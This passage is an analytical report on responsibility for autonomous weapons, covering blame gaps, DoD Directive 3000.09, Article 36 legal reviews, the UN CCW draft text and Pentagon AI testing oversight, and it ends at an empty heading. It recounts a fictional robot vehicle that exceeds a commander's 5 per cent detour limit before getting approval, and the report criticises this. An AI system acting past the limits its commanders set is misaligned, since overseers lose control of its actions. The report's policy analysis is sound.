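If the ministry sets the right figure but the company trains the drone on too few pictures of farm machinery, the drone may hit four civilian vehicles in 100. The engineers are then to blame, and the inspector who approved their work probably is too.

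A commander might instead take a drone that meets its standard and send it over a town at night. The deaths that follow are the commander's fault, provided someone had explained the drone's limits beforehand. That condition was not met in the earlier grain lorry case, because nobody had told the unit about the camera angle.

Finally, suppose that everyone did their job. The drone attacks 100 vehicles, and one of them is a family's van. Simpson and Müller hold that nobody is to blame, since we cannot blame people for failing to do what morality did not require of them. The family had a right not to be killed, and the attack overrode it, but they distinguish this from a wrong that somebody ought to have prevented. They call the result a blameworthiness gap and accept it. (In their wording, such a death falls "outside" the tolerance level, meaning beyond what the weapon had to achieve. Engineers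 would more naturally call it a failure within tolerance.)

The scheme fits the Tornado case quite well. The designers would answer for the overly broad classification rule and the managers for leaving a known fault in place, but the crew, who followed their rules, would not.

### Consent, measurement and the victims

The family in the van never agreed to the figure of one in 100. Simpson and Müller illustrate this objection by imagining the world of *The Wind in the Willows* when only toads own cars. The moles and badgers face a new risk that they did not choose and do not benefit from.

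Simpson and Müller answer that civilians in a war zone are already at risk from human soldiers. Similarly, a new dam exposes the villagers below it to the danger that it will burst, but they are better off if the river used to drown more of them. They add a condition about fairness. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another cuts deaths to 11 by raising the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because it sacrifices some people's safety for others'. They would accept a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, since everyone gains. Autonomous weapons can resemble this last policy by taking one side's soldiers out of danger and making the other side's civilians safer.

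A low average risk can still be unfairly distributed, though. If the drone spares most civilians but mistakes combine harvesters for tanks more often than a human crew would, farmers face more danger so that others may face less. By Simpson and Müller's own standard, the tolerance would have to hold for farmers as well as for the population. Drones with a lower error rate can also hit more civilian vehicles if they attack more often. Human crews who attack 1,000 vehicles and err twice in 100 hit 20 civilian ones, while drones cheap enough to attack 5,000 and err once in 100 hit 50. The ministry would have to limit the number of attacks as well as the error rate.

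The ministry that sets the tolerance may also buy the weapon and fight the war, which would make it the judge in its own case, and the people who bear the risk cannot vote it out. Simpson and Müller give international organisations the task of holding badly governed states to the laws of war, but a well-governed state is also tempted to judge in its own favour.

Even perfect records of a campaign may not show whether a drone's mistakes came from bad engineering or bad luck. If each attack is independent, a drone that exactly meets a standard of one civilian vehicle hit per 100 attacks will hit two or more in about 26 per cent of campaigns of 100 attacks. A drone with twice the permitted rate will hit one or none in about 40 per cent of them. The rate may also change in service. Simpson and Müller expect the enemy to learn to use camouflage and human shields, and Holland Michel warns that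 a system can become unpredictable in service after behaving well in validation. The ministry may then be relying on a failure rate that is no longer accurate.

Matthias had already dismissed statistics as an answer. He wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, errors are still possible. He is right that a rate cannot explain why the drone chose this van, but it can show whether somebody failed in a duty, and Simpson and Müller need it only for that purpose.

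Simpson and Müller say that a drug company is responsible for the harm its product does, even when it did nothing blameworthy, and may owe compensation. They also allow that the law could be stricter than morality and make somebody liable for every failure, which would encourage safer design. Such a law seems the best answer when nobody is to blame, because the family would not have to prove a fault hidden in secret test data.

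A remedy involves more than money. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) describes the right to a remedy as including a hearing before an independent and impartial body. The ministry should have to show such a body its tests, its licence and the records of the flight, so that any claim that nobody was to blame can be checked independently.

### Where blame lands in practice

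After real accidents, somebody usually takes the blame, though philosophers worry that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that it tends to be the nearest operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. No instrument in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks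 after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it primarily to human error. A presidential commission described the wider failings, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

The officer whom an army board wanted to reprimand for the loss of the F/A-18 was in a similar position. A clear division of duties ought to protect such people, because a commander who kept to the licence can prove it, but it could also expose them. Investigators can find a breach of written limits in a flight log in an afternoon, whereas finding a flaw in the training data may take months, and the ministry is unlikely to volunteer that its own tolerance was too loose. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) draws on Simpson and Müller to argue that autonomous weapons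 would lift moral burdens from young soldiers by spreading responsibility among operators, contractors and others. Elish's cases give reason to doubt that responsibility would spread so evenly.

Holland Michel uses the term "accountability surface" for the extent to which people can be made to answer for undue harm in war. He adapts it from computer security, where a system's "attack surface" is the extent to which hackers can get at it. He asks whether any new tool will enlarge or shrink the accountability surface. A tool could reduce civilian deaths and still make it less likely that anyone answers for those that still occur. Adding people to the process does not always help. An analyst may accept a faulty detection, a planner may then overrate the target, and the officer who orders the strike may have no way to spot either mistake.

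*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who expects autonomous weapons to be more accurate than people. It objects that armed forces mostly combine people with machines, and calls for rethinking war-crimes law so that responsibility does not fall on the wrong person. If armed forces do mostly work this way, the ministry would have to set a tolerance for the software and its tired operators together, not just for the drone.

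### Human control and human command

Campaigners and diplomats have often asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons without saying exactly what it means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person present is not enough, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on, or may not understand what the system can do.

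They set two conditions, adapted from a theory of free will that ties responsibility to rational control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. The drone that cannot tell a harvester from a tank fails this condition because the most important fact does not affect what it does. Under the "tracing" condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A failure that the ministry tolerated can meet this condition because it can be traced to the officials who accepted one death in 100, and they can be made to defend that figure even if it was right.

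Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think control is the wrong aim because armies buy autonomous machines for their speed and their ability to work without a radio link, and constant supervision would waste both. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, a term from a 2023 paper by Devitt. They tie it to mission command, the military practice in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to work out how to do it. They deny that there is a responsibility gap, because people always make the decisions that lead to a machine's deployment.

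The proposal's example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander picks the partly hidden one and orders the vehicle to report back if any detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

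Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative a good sergeant would show. But the vehicle exceeded a limit the commander had set, and approval came after the detour had begun. If the soldier had died on the detour, Sparrow's question about the commander would have arisen again. Hepworth and colleagues would answer that the military unit as a whole is accountable. That would not settle whether the commander, the manufacturer or the officials who certified the vehicle would have to explain the death to the soldier's family.

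## Approval rules for autonomous weapons in the American directive and the UN draft text

Simpson and Müller imagine a public authority that licenses each weapon and fixes how often it may fail. The nearest American equivalent is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (DoD) first issued in November 2012. The current text, DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It lists the officials who must agree before the armed forces develop or use an autonomous weapon, and what they must check first, but it sets no permitted failure rate.

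### Human judgement and senior approval

The central rule requires designers to leave a weapon's commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate". Because the rule covers the use of force rather than every movement of the machine, a commander could probably satisfy it by choosing the area, time and kind of target before launch, even if nobody is watching when the weapon strikes. The loose wording has a practical purpose, since a ship's crew under missile attack has less time to deliberate than people planning a raid on a building. But because the rule states no minimum, an investigator would struggle to prove that someone broke it.

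Most autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding (operational use), in addition to meeting the ordinary purchasing rules. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. Because formal development begins only after the early design work, a company may have spent heavily on a weapon before any senior official reviews it.

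In the first round, the officials examine a plan. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also need a preliminary legal review and a test plan whose rigour matches the harm a mistaken attack could do.

In the second round they examine results. Testers must have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Lawyers must have finished their review, and operators must have training that explains the weapon's limits. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. In the case of the grain lorry, the new downward-pointing camera was such a change.

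Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be tested, including those that need no senior approval. The service that owns the weapon tests it under standards that the Pentagon's test offices oversee. After the first operational tests, the service must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features.

DoD defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. This role resembles that of Simpson and Müller's authority, but the Under Secretary works for the organisation that buys and uses the weapon.

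### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

Other weapons must meet the directive's standards but do not need the senior review. The broadest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Another covers weapons that defend an occupied base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attack, if they target equipment and an operator can intervene. Weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

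Aegis and Patriot would probably qualify as defences of ships and bases. But the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado even though they had the power to hold fire, and senior officials reviewing the system might have asked why its classification rule was so broad.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review and its conditions. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so on a plain reading these remain in force. It also sets no expiry date, so a weapon fielded in an emergency could stay in service long afterwards.

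### A loitering munition and a target list

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose an army operator draws a box on a map and tells the munition to destroy any tank of a certain model inside it within 40 minutes. Under the directive's definitions, choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. The operator would have to choose an individual tank or a particular formation, such as a column that a reconnaissance aircraft has just found. The munition therefore selects its own targets, no exemption applies, and the army needs both rounds of approval.

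If the operator picked one tank on a video screen and the munition then homed in on it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and the army could skip the senior review. A munition that offered both modes would need the review, as would an operator-guided model after a software update that let it select targets without the operator. The army would need new approval to use an approved munition against lorries, or over towns, if the change went substantially beyond what the officials had first agreed to.

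Suppose a headquarters buys a program that combines intercepted calls, drone video and satellite images into a list of 300 suggested targets a day. An officer approves or rejects each one, and aircraft bomb the approved ones. The directive does not apply, because stand-alone software is not a weapon system. If a manufacturer built the same software into a weapon, DoD would treat the weapon as semi-autonomous, because its definition of that term includes equipment that identifies and prioritises potential targets for an operator. The directive would then require testing and a legal review, but still not the senior review.

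The program would show the officer 9,000 targets in 30 days. An army that fired 100 loitering munitions in the same period could make at most 100 attacks with them. Yet the American directive requires senior officials to approve the munition at two stages and does not require their approval for the program, though other testing rules may cover it.

The department distinguishes between weapons by whether an officer controls each choice, but its definition sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a second source of information. If the system attacked every target on the list unless the officer objected, it would count as an autonomous weapon under human supervision. The difference between requiring the officer's approval and allowing the officer to object matters little if the officer approves everything.

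A defender of the present rule could fairly argue that the review should stay narrow, because staffs use software for almost everything and three officials could not review every planning tool. But that argument does not explain why software that nominates people and buildings for attack should be exempt.

### Changes since 2023

The 2023 revision changed procedure more than policy. DoD (2012) already required approval before development and again before fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on development.

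It is unclear how often officials use the procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Every weapon until then may have qualified for an exemption, or the reviews may have been secret.

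The 2023 directive appears to still be in force, since no replacement has become public. In July, Tan (2026) called for an update to its definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Meanwhile, pressure for speed has grown. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump directed the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster. Hegseth then created a new position to manage uncrewed systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

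In November Hegseth also issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes that process as historically lengthy. Many of these weapons already need no senior review because they defend bases and ships. There is no public evidence that any of these measures amended or waived the directive. But a waiver could be secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that the Pentagon has bypassed the review for a particular weapon.

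### The legal review and software updates

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires a legal review. Under Article 36, member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol. It conducts legal reviews under its own law-of-war programme, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains.

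Article 36 lets each state decide who conducts the review. The reviewers are usually lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed forces, advised by engineers and sometimes doctors, so the lawyer who can stop a weapon generally works for the government that wants it. In the United States, each service must ensure that lawyers review the weapons it buys. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure, and states need not publish the results, so few people outside government will see the reasoning.

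A lawyer reviewing a new artillery shell can ask how far it strays and what its fragments do to a body. A loitering munition's ability to attack only lawful targets depends much more on where and when a commander uses it. The lawyer reviewing it needs to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, how that rate changes at dusk, in snow, or when the enemy uses decoys, and what happens when the munition loses its radio link. If testers tried it only in open desert, the lawyer can limit approval to open desert. An overall accuracy score would not show any of this, just as it did not show the false alarms of the army's classifier.

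Updates raise the question of when an old weapon becomes a new one. Suppose testers show a munition 900 tanks and 100 tractors, and it identifies 810 tanks and 99 tractors correctly, an accuracy of 90.9 per cent. After retraining, it identifies 855 tanks and 96 tractors correctly, and its accuracy rises to 95.1 per cent. But it now mistakes four of the 100 tractors for tanks, up from one. The lawyer who approved the earlier version might not have accepted that risk to farmers.

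An engineer who replaces a missile's fuse can be fairly confident that the guidance still works as before. But retraining a model can change numbers throughout it, so the model may improve on one kind of picture and get worse on another. Yet if engineers update the munition every week to keep up with enemy camouflage, a full legal review of each version would be far too slow.

A sensible compromise would be for lawyers to set limits in the first review, such as a maximum error rate for civilian vehicles. Testers would repeat the relevant tests after every update, and the lawyers would review the weapon again if the results broke a limit or the army changed the targets or the place of use. DoD requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases, but the directive does not state how small a change must be to need no review. If the programme office decides, it will have a conflict of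 interest, because a review could delay its own product.

Article 36 might also cover the targeting program, since "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", but lawyers disagree about this. The United States has accepted wider coverage in the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The states that endorse it, more than 50 by late 2024, promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training against automation bias, and testing throughout a system's life. Russia and China did not endorse it. A state that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty, and no inspector checks compliance.

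### The UN draft text

Diplomats have been trying to agree on common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. The group would therefore write the rules before anyone decided whether they would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" over 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

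The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This definition is close to the American one, and both exclude software that only recommends targets. The draft also includes provisions on testing and on training for the chain of command, and states that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines.

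The draft referred to a "chain of human command and control". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to this wording in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), because such chains must always be human. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a later paragraph on oversight by a "responsible chain of command", which was meant to ensure that a person could assess whether the law permitted an attack. These phrases require somebody to be in charge, but they don't specify whether the general who approved the weapon or the lieutenant who launched it must explain a particular death.

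The draft also dealt with legal reviews. Mexico's delegate supported them as a way to identify in advance the conditions in which a weapon would be lawful, according to a UN transcript. A review would then set limits on a weapon's use, like the lawyer's limit to open desert, as well as approve or reject it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to member states at a meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Users would also have to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances.

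Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The earlier drafts therefore reliably show what the group discussed, but not what every state accepted. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

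### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without authorising treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked them under the consensus rule. Member states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument. They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished.

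Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Austria had warned in September that if each state interprets those laws for itself, a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine them.

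SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes a two-tier structure that many supporters favour. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law and restrict the rest. They still disagree about which weapons belong in each group. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, according to a working paper (ICRC, 2026).

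Russia replies that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons, and it expects the weapons to reduce harm in war. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In another UN transcript, Türkiye states that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

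Russia and Türkiye are right that a commander who deliberately bombs civilians breaks existing law, whatever the machine did. Their argument is weaker on testing and review before a weapon is used. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how many tractors a munition must be tested against, or when an update requires a new review. If every state answers those questions privately, outsiders will find it hard to tell a careful review from a perfunctory one.

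A treaty that only repeated the call for "appropriate" human judgement would not help much. It would need duties that others can check, such as reporting that a review took place and the conditions under which the reviewers approved the weapon. The expert group can propose such duties by 2028, but any member state could block them.

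## Who tests the Pentagon's AI systems

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 rely on test results from other people. For software that the directive exempts, such as a program that lists targets, ordinary testing may be the only check before troops use it. Testing begins at the company, continues under the programme office, and ends with a test agency of the service that will use the system. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the most important tests and reports on them to Congress.

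### From the developer to Congress

The company that develops the army's vehicle classifier also tests it first, either at its own expense or by recovering the cost through the contract price. It keeps the training images, the labels and the records of earlier versions that failed. It can withhold a version its engineers distrust, but the army learns about the failures only if the contract requires the company to disclose them.

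Developmental testing overlaps with this work. The programme office pays for it from the programme's budget, keeps the results and can send a poor version back. The milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may enter its next phase, holds the power to halt the whole programme. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test plan for the largest programmes. For other programmes under oversight, the Under Secretary independently analyses the test data and advises the milestone decision authority.

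The department has also published guidebooks for this stage. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, it advises testers to study early how far users trust the machine and how well they work with it, because problems with either are expensive to fix later. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook for autonomous systems, in which it recommends assurance cases and runtime assurance. An assurance case consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and an argument linking the two. Runtime assurance usually means using a simpler program to monitor the main one and take over if the main one leaves safe limits. The guidebooks are only advisory, so a programme manager who is running late can ignore them.

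Each service has an operational test agency that does not answer to the programme manager. The programme usually pays for the agency's tests, so a manager who is short of money has a reason to want them small. The agency holds the results and the test images, which the developer has never seen. On major programmes, federal law largely keeps the contractor's employees out of the test. The agency can report that a classifier failed but cannot cancel it.

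Besides scoring the model, the manual requires these agencies to test it inside the complete system, with its users, and work out what its errors would lead to. If the company compressed the classifier to fit a small computer on the drone, the agency must consider whether the compressed version performs worse than the laboratory version. It must also allow for chance, since training a model twice on the same pictures can produce two models that behave differently.

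Congress created the Director's office in 1983. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) traces the decision to scandals over weak testing, among them the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Director's staff do not run the tests. By law, the operational test of a major programme may not begin until the Director has approved the plan. Full production may not begin until the Director has told the Secretary and Congress whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Director also approves plans for live-fire tests, which show how well a system and its crew would survive an attack, and the number of test articles the programme must buy for them, as DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* explains. (DAU is the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's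 buyers.)

These powers let the Director delay a programme but not end it. The Secretary can order production even after a damning report, and then only Congress can refuse to fund it. The classifier would probably cost too little to count as a major programme, so the Director would oversee it only after adding it to the office's oversight list.

### The cut to the Director's office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

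Published counts of the cut differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians, and a planned staff of 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The letter from Warren's office cites the same study for a starting figure of 126, and it is unclear why that differs from 89. Warren and her co-signers do not mention that the office had regained 15 posts by January.

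The recovery was uneven. The group that covers cyber assessments had nine of its original ten posts back by January 2026, while the group for land warfare, which would deal with the army's classifier, had five of its original 19.

The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had about three programmes for each authorised civilian post before the order, nearly six immediately afterwards, and just under four by January 2026. Staff who had specialised in one kind of weapon had to take on others. GAO reports that they told its auditors the loss of expertise made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

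Hegseth's order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that managed the Pentagon's raw test data. The Director's staff had trouble accessing that data for about two months and lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

Members of both armed services committees object that the Pentagon gave no analysis to justify the cut. In October 2025 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cut "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight doubts that the office can still do what the law requires. Congress has since passed a law requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's duties.

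Hegseth's argument has some merit, because the services already run their own tests and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's work. The staff who warned GAO about the risks had just lost most of their colleagues, so they were not neutral. But losing access to test data did concrete harm, and it is hard to see how that helped anyone field weapons faster. According to Warren's office, the Pentagon had also removed all the Director's unclassified annual reports from the testing office's public website by 31 July 2026.

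Programmes can also bypass the office through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding that avoids the ordinary major-programme process. AI projects that need to move quickly are obvious candidates for this route. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the Director's list. Some of the Director's staff told GAO they feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests.

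### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI and its policy on "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memorandum listed six tenets of that approach, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how far the department has carried this out.

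GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the study, lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, and software that recognises targets. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

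Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not match the Responsible AI tenets. Testers judge a system against its requirements, so if the army never requires that operators be able to trace a classifier's mistakes, a tester has no grounds for failing one whose mistakes they can't trace.

Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and three did not know whether anyone would. Without monitoring, an office may not learn of a new fault until someone has been killed.

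Six said their teams had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Every system that identifies targets has risks in the field, so finding some shows that a team has at least looked. The teams that found none may have been at an early stage, as some of these projects were, or may not have looked.

GAO cautions that the survey's ten cases cannot show how common a problem is across the department, where officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The findings on the ten projects depend largely on what officials said about their own work. Those officials answered before the AI strategy of January 2026, so the survey cannot show what the strategy changed.

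A 2023 memorandum authorised the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, to hire ten people for Responsible AI work, including an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of these posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. CDAO records from April 2026 that GAO obtained listed 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan as unfinished.

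CDAO officials also acknowledged that the working council responsible for coordinating this effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four components told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during that time. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble learning about other components' practices while setting up their own oversight. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter to define its duties or how often it must meet.

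Nobody broke a binding rule by neglecting the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they came from a memo, not a department instruction. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO's earlier recommendation that the department define and identify its AI workforce also remains open. Until the department does so, it cannot know whether it has enough people who can test AI.

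### Speed and waivers in the January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the CDAO to measure how quickly projects reach users and to rank many of them by speed and impact. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release.

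This timetable is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's manual on operational testing, which excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The department plans to update the manual once testers have better procedures for both. The newest commercial models are generative, and many companies train them partly by reinforcement learning. The 30-day deadline therefore applies to the systems on which the manual gives testers the least guidance.

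Hegseth also called on the department to "eliminate blockers to data sharing", to permission to run software on military networks, to "test and evaluation and certification", and to contracting. It is unclear whether he wanted to make testing easier and faster or saw testing itself as an obstacle. The parallel with data sharing, which he clearly wants more of, allows the first reading, but his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, takes the second reading and argues that the strategy turns oversight into a negotiable exception. Hegseth's speech on the subject was also ambiguous. He listed barriers to testing alongside barriers to data sharing and said, "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient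 AI development*.

The Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It cannot waive the operational test of a major programme, which Congress requires by law. But the rule that testers must keep some data from the developer comes from the department's manual, so on paper the Board could waive it, and outsiders do not know whether it has.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up this Board and approves the largest programmes' developmental test plans. Since August 2025, the Under Secretary has also supervised the CDAO, who previously reported to the Deputy Secretary. An Under Secretary who insisted on another month of tests would be delaying projects whose speed his or her own staff must report on.

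Hurrying is reasonable in some ways, because new models are usually better than old ones, and a unit that waits a year for a thorough test may make more mistakes in the meantime than one that accepts a lightly tested update. Hegseth also ordered project offices to try software with operators and collect their feedback within days, which is a kind of testing. He wants programme managers to insist on open interfaces, with enough documentation for outsiders to connect their own software without the main contractor's help. Independent testers could use those interfaces too. But operators can report only the errors they notice, which may include false flags but not a hidden launcher that the software failed to flag.

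### Contracts and the right to test

A government tester can examine only what the contract makes available. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 purchases of AI by four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Only four of the 13 were the Pentagon's, and GAO did not choose them as a representative sample, but the difficulties it describes are general.

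In some cases a company offered its product before the agency had specified what it needed from AI. Testers then have no specification to test against, and the agency may end up writing one that describes what the product already does. Agencies also told GAO that they buy AI as a service, meaning the supplier provides the AI's outputs on an ongoing basis. If the supplier also runs the model on its own computers, it could change the model overnight, and the test results would then describe a version no longer in use.

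Data rights matter just as much. The Pentagon's manual requires that the withheld test data contain nothing the developer used to build or tune the model. Suppose the army tests its classifier on 1,000 such pictures, but 400 of them come from a public collection that the company also used for training. The classifier labels all 400 correctly, because it has already learned them, and gets 540 of the other 600 right. It scores 94 per cent on the test but is right only 90 per cent of the time on new pictures. The army's testers could discover the overlap only by comparing their pictures with the company's, so they need a contractual right to see the training data or to have someone search it for them.

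The Air Force had a related problem. According to Bot Mutiny, it complained in its response to GAO's survey that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

The Pentagon should settle such rights before it signs a contract, while the company still wants the sale. For the classifier, the army would need advance notice of each change to the model, permission to test every version, and the right to pass the results to the operational test agency. The manual provides for testers to contribute to contracts for this reason. But GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, including which terms on data rights and testing had worked. A contracting officer could therefore repeat a mistake that a colleague elsewhere had already made. The Pentagon agreed to start collecting these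 lessons.

### Who should decide whether a system meets its specification

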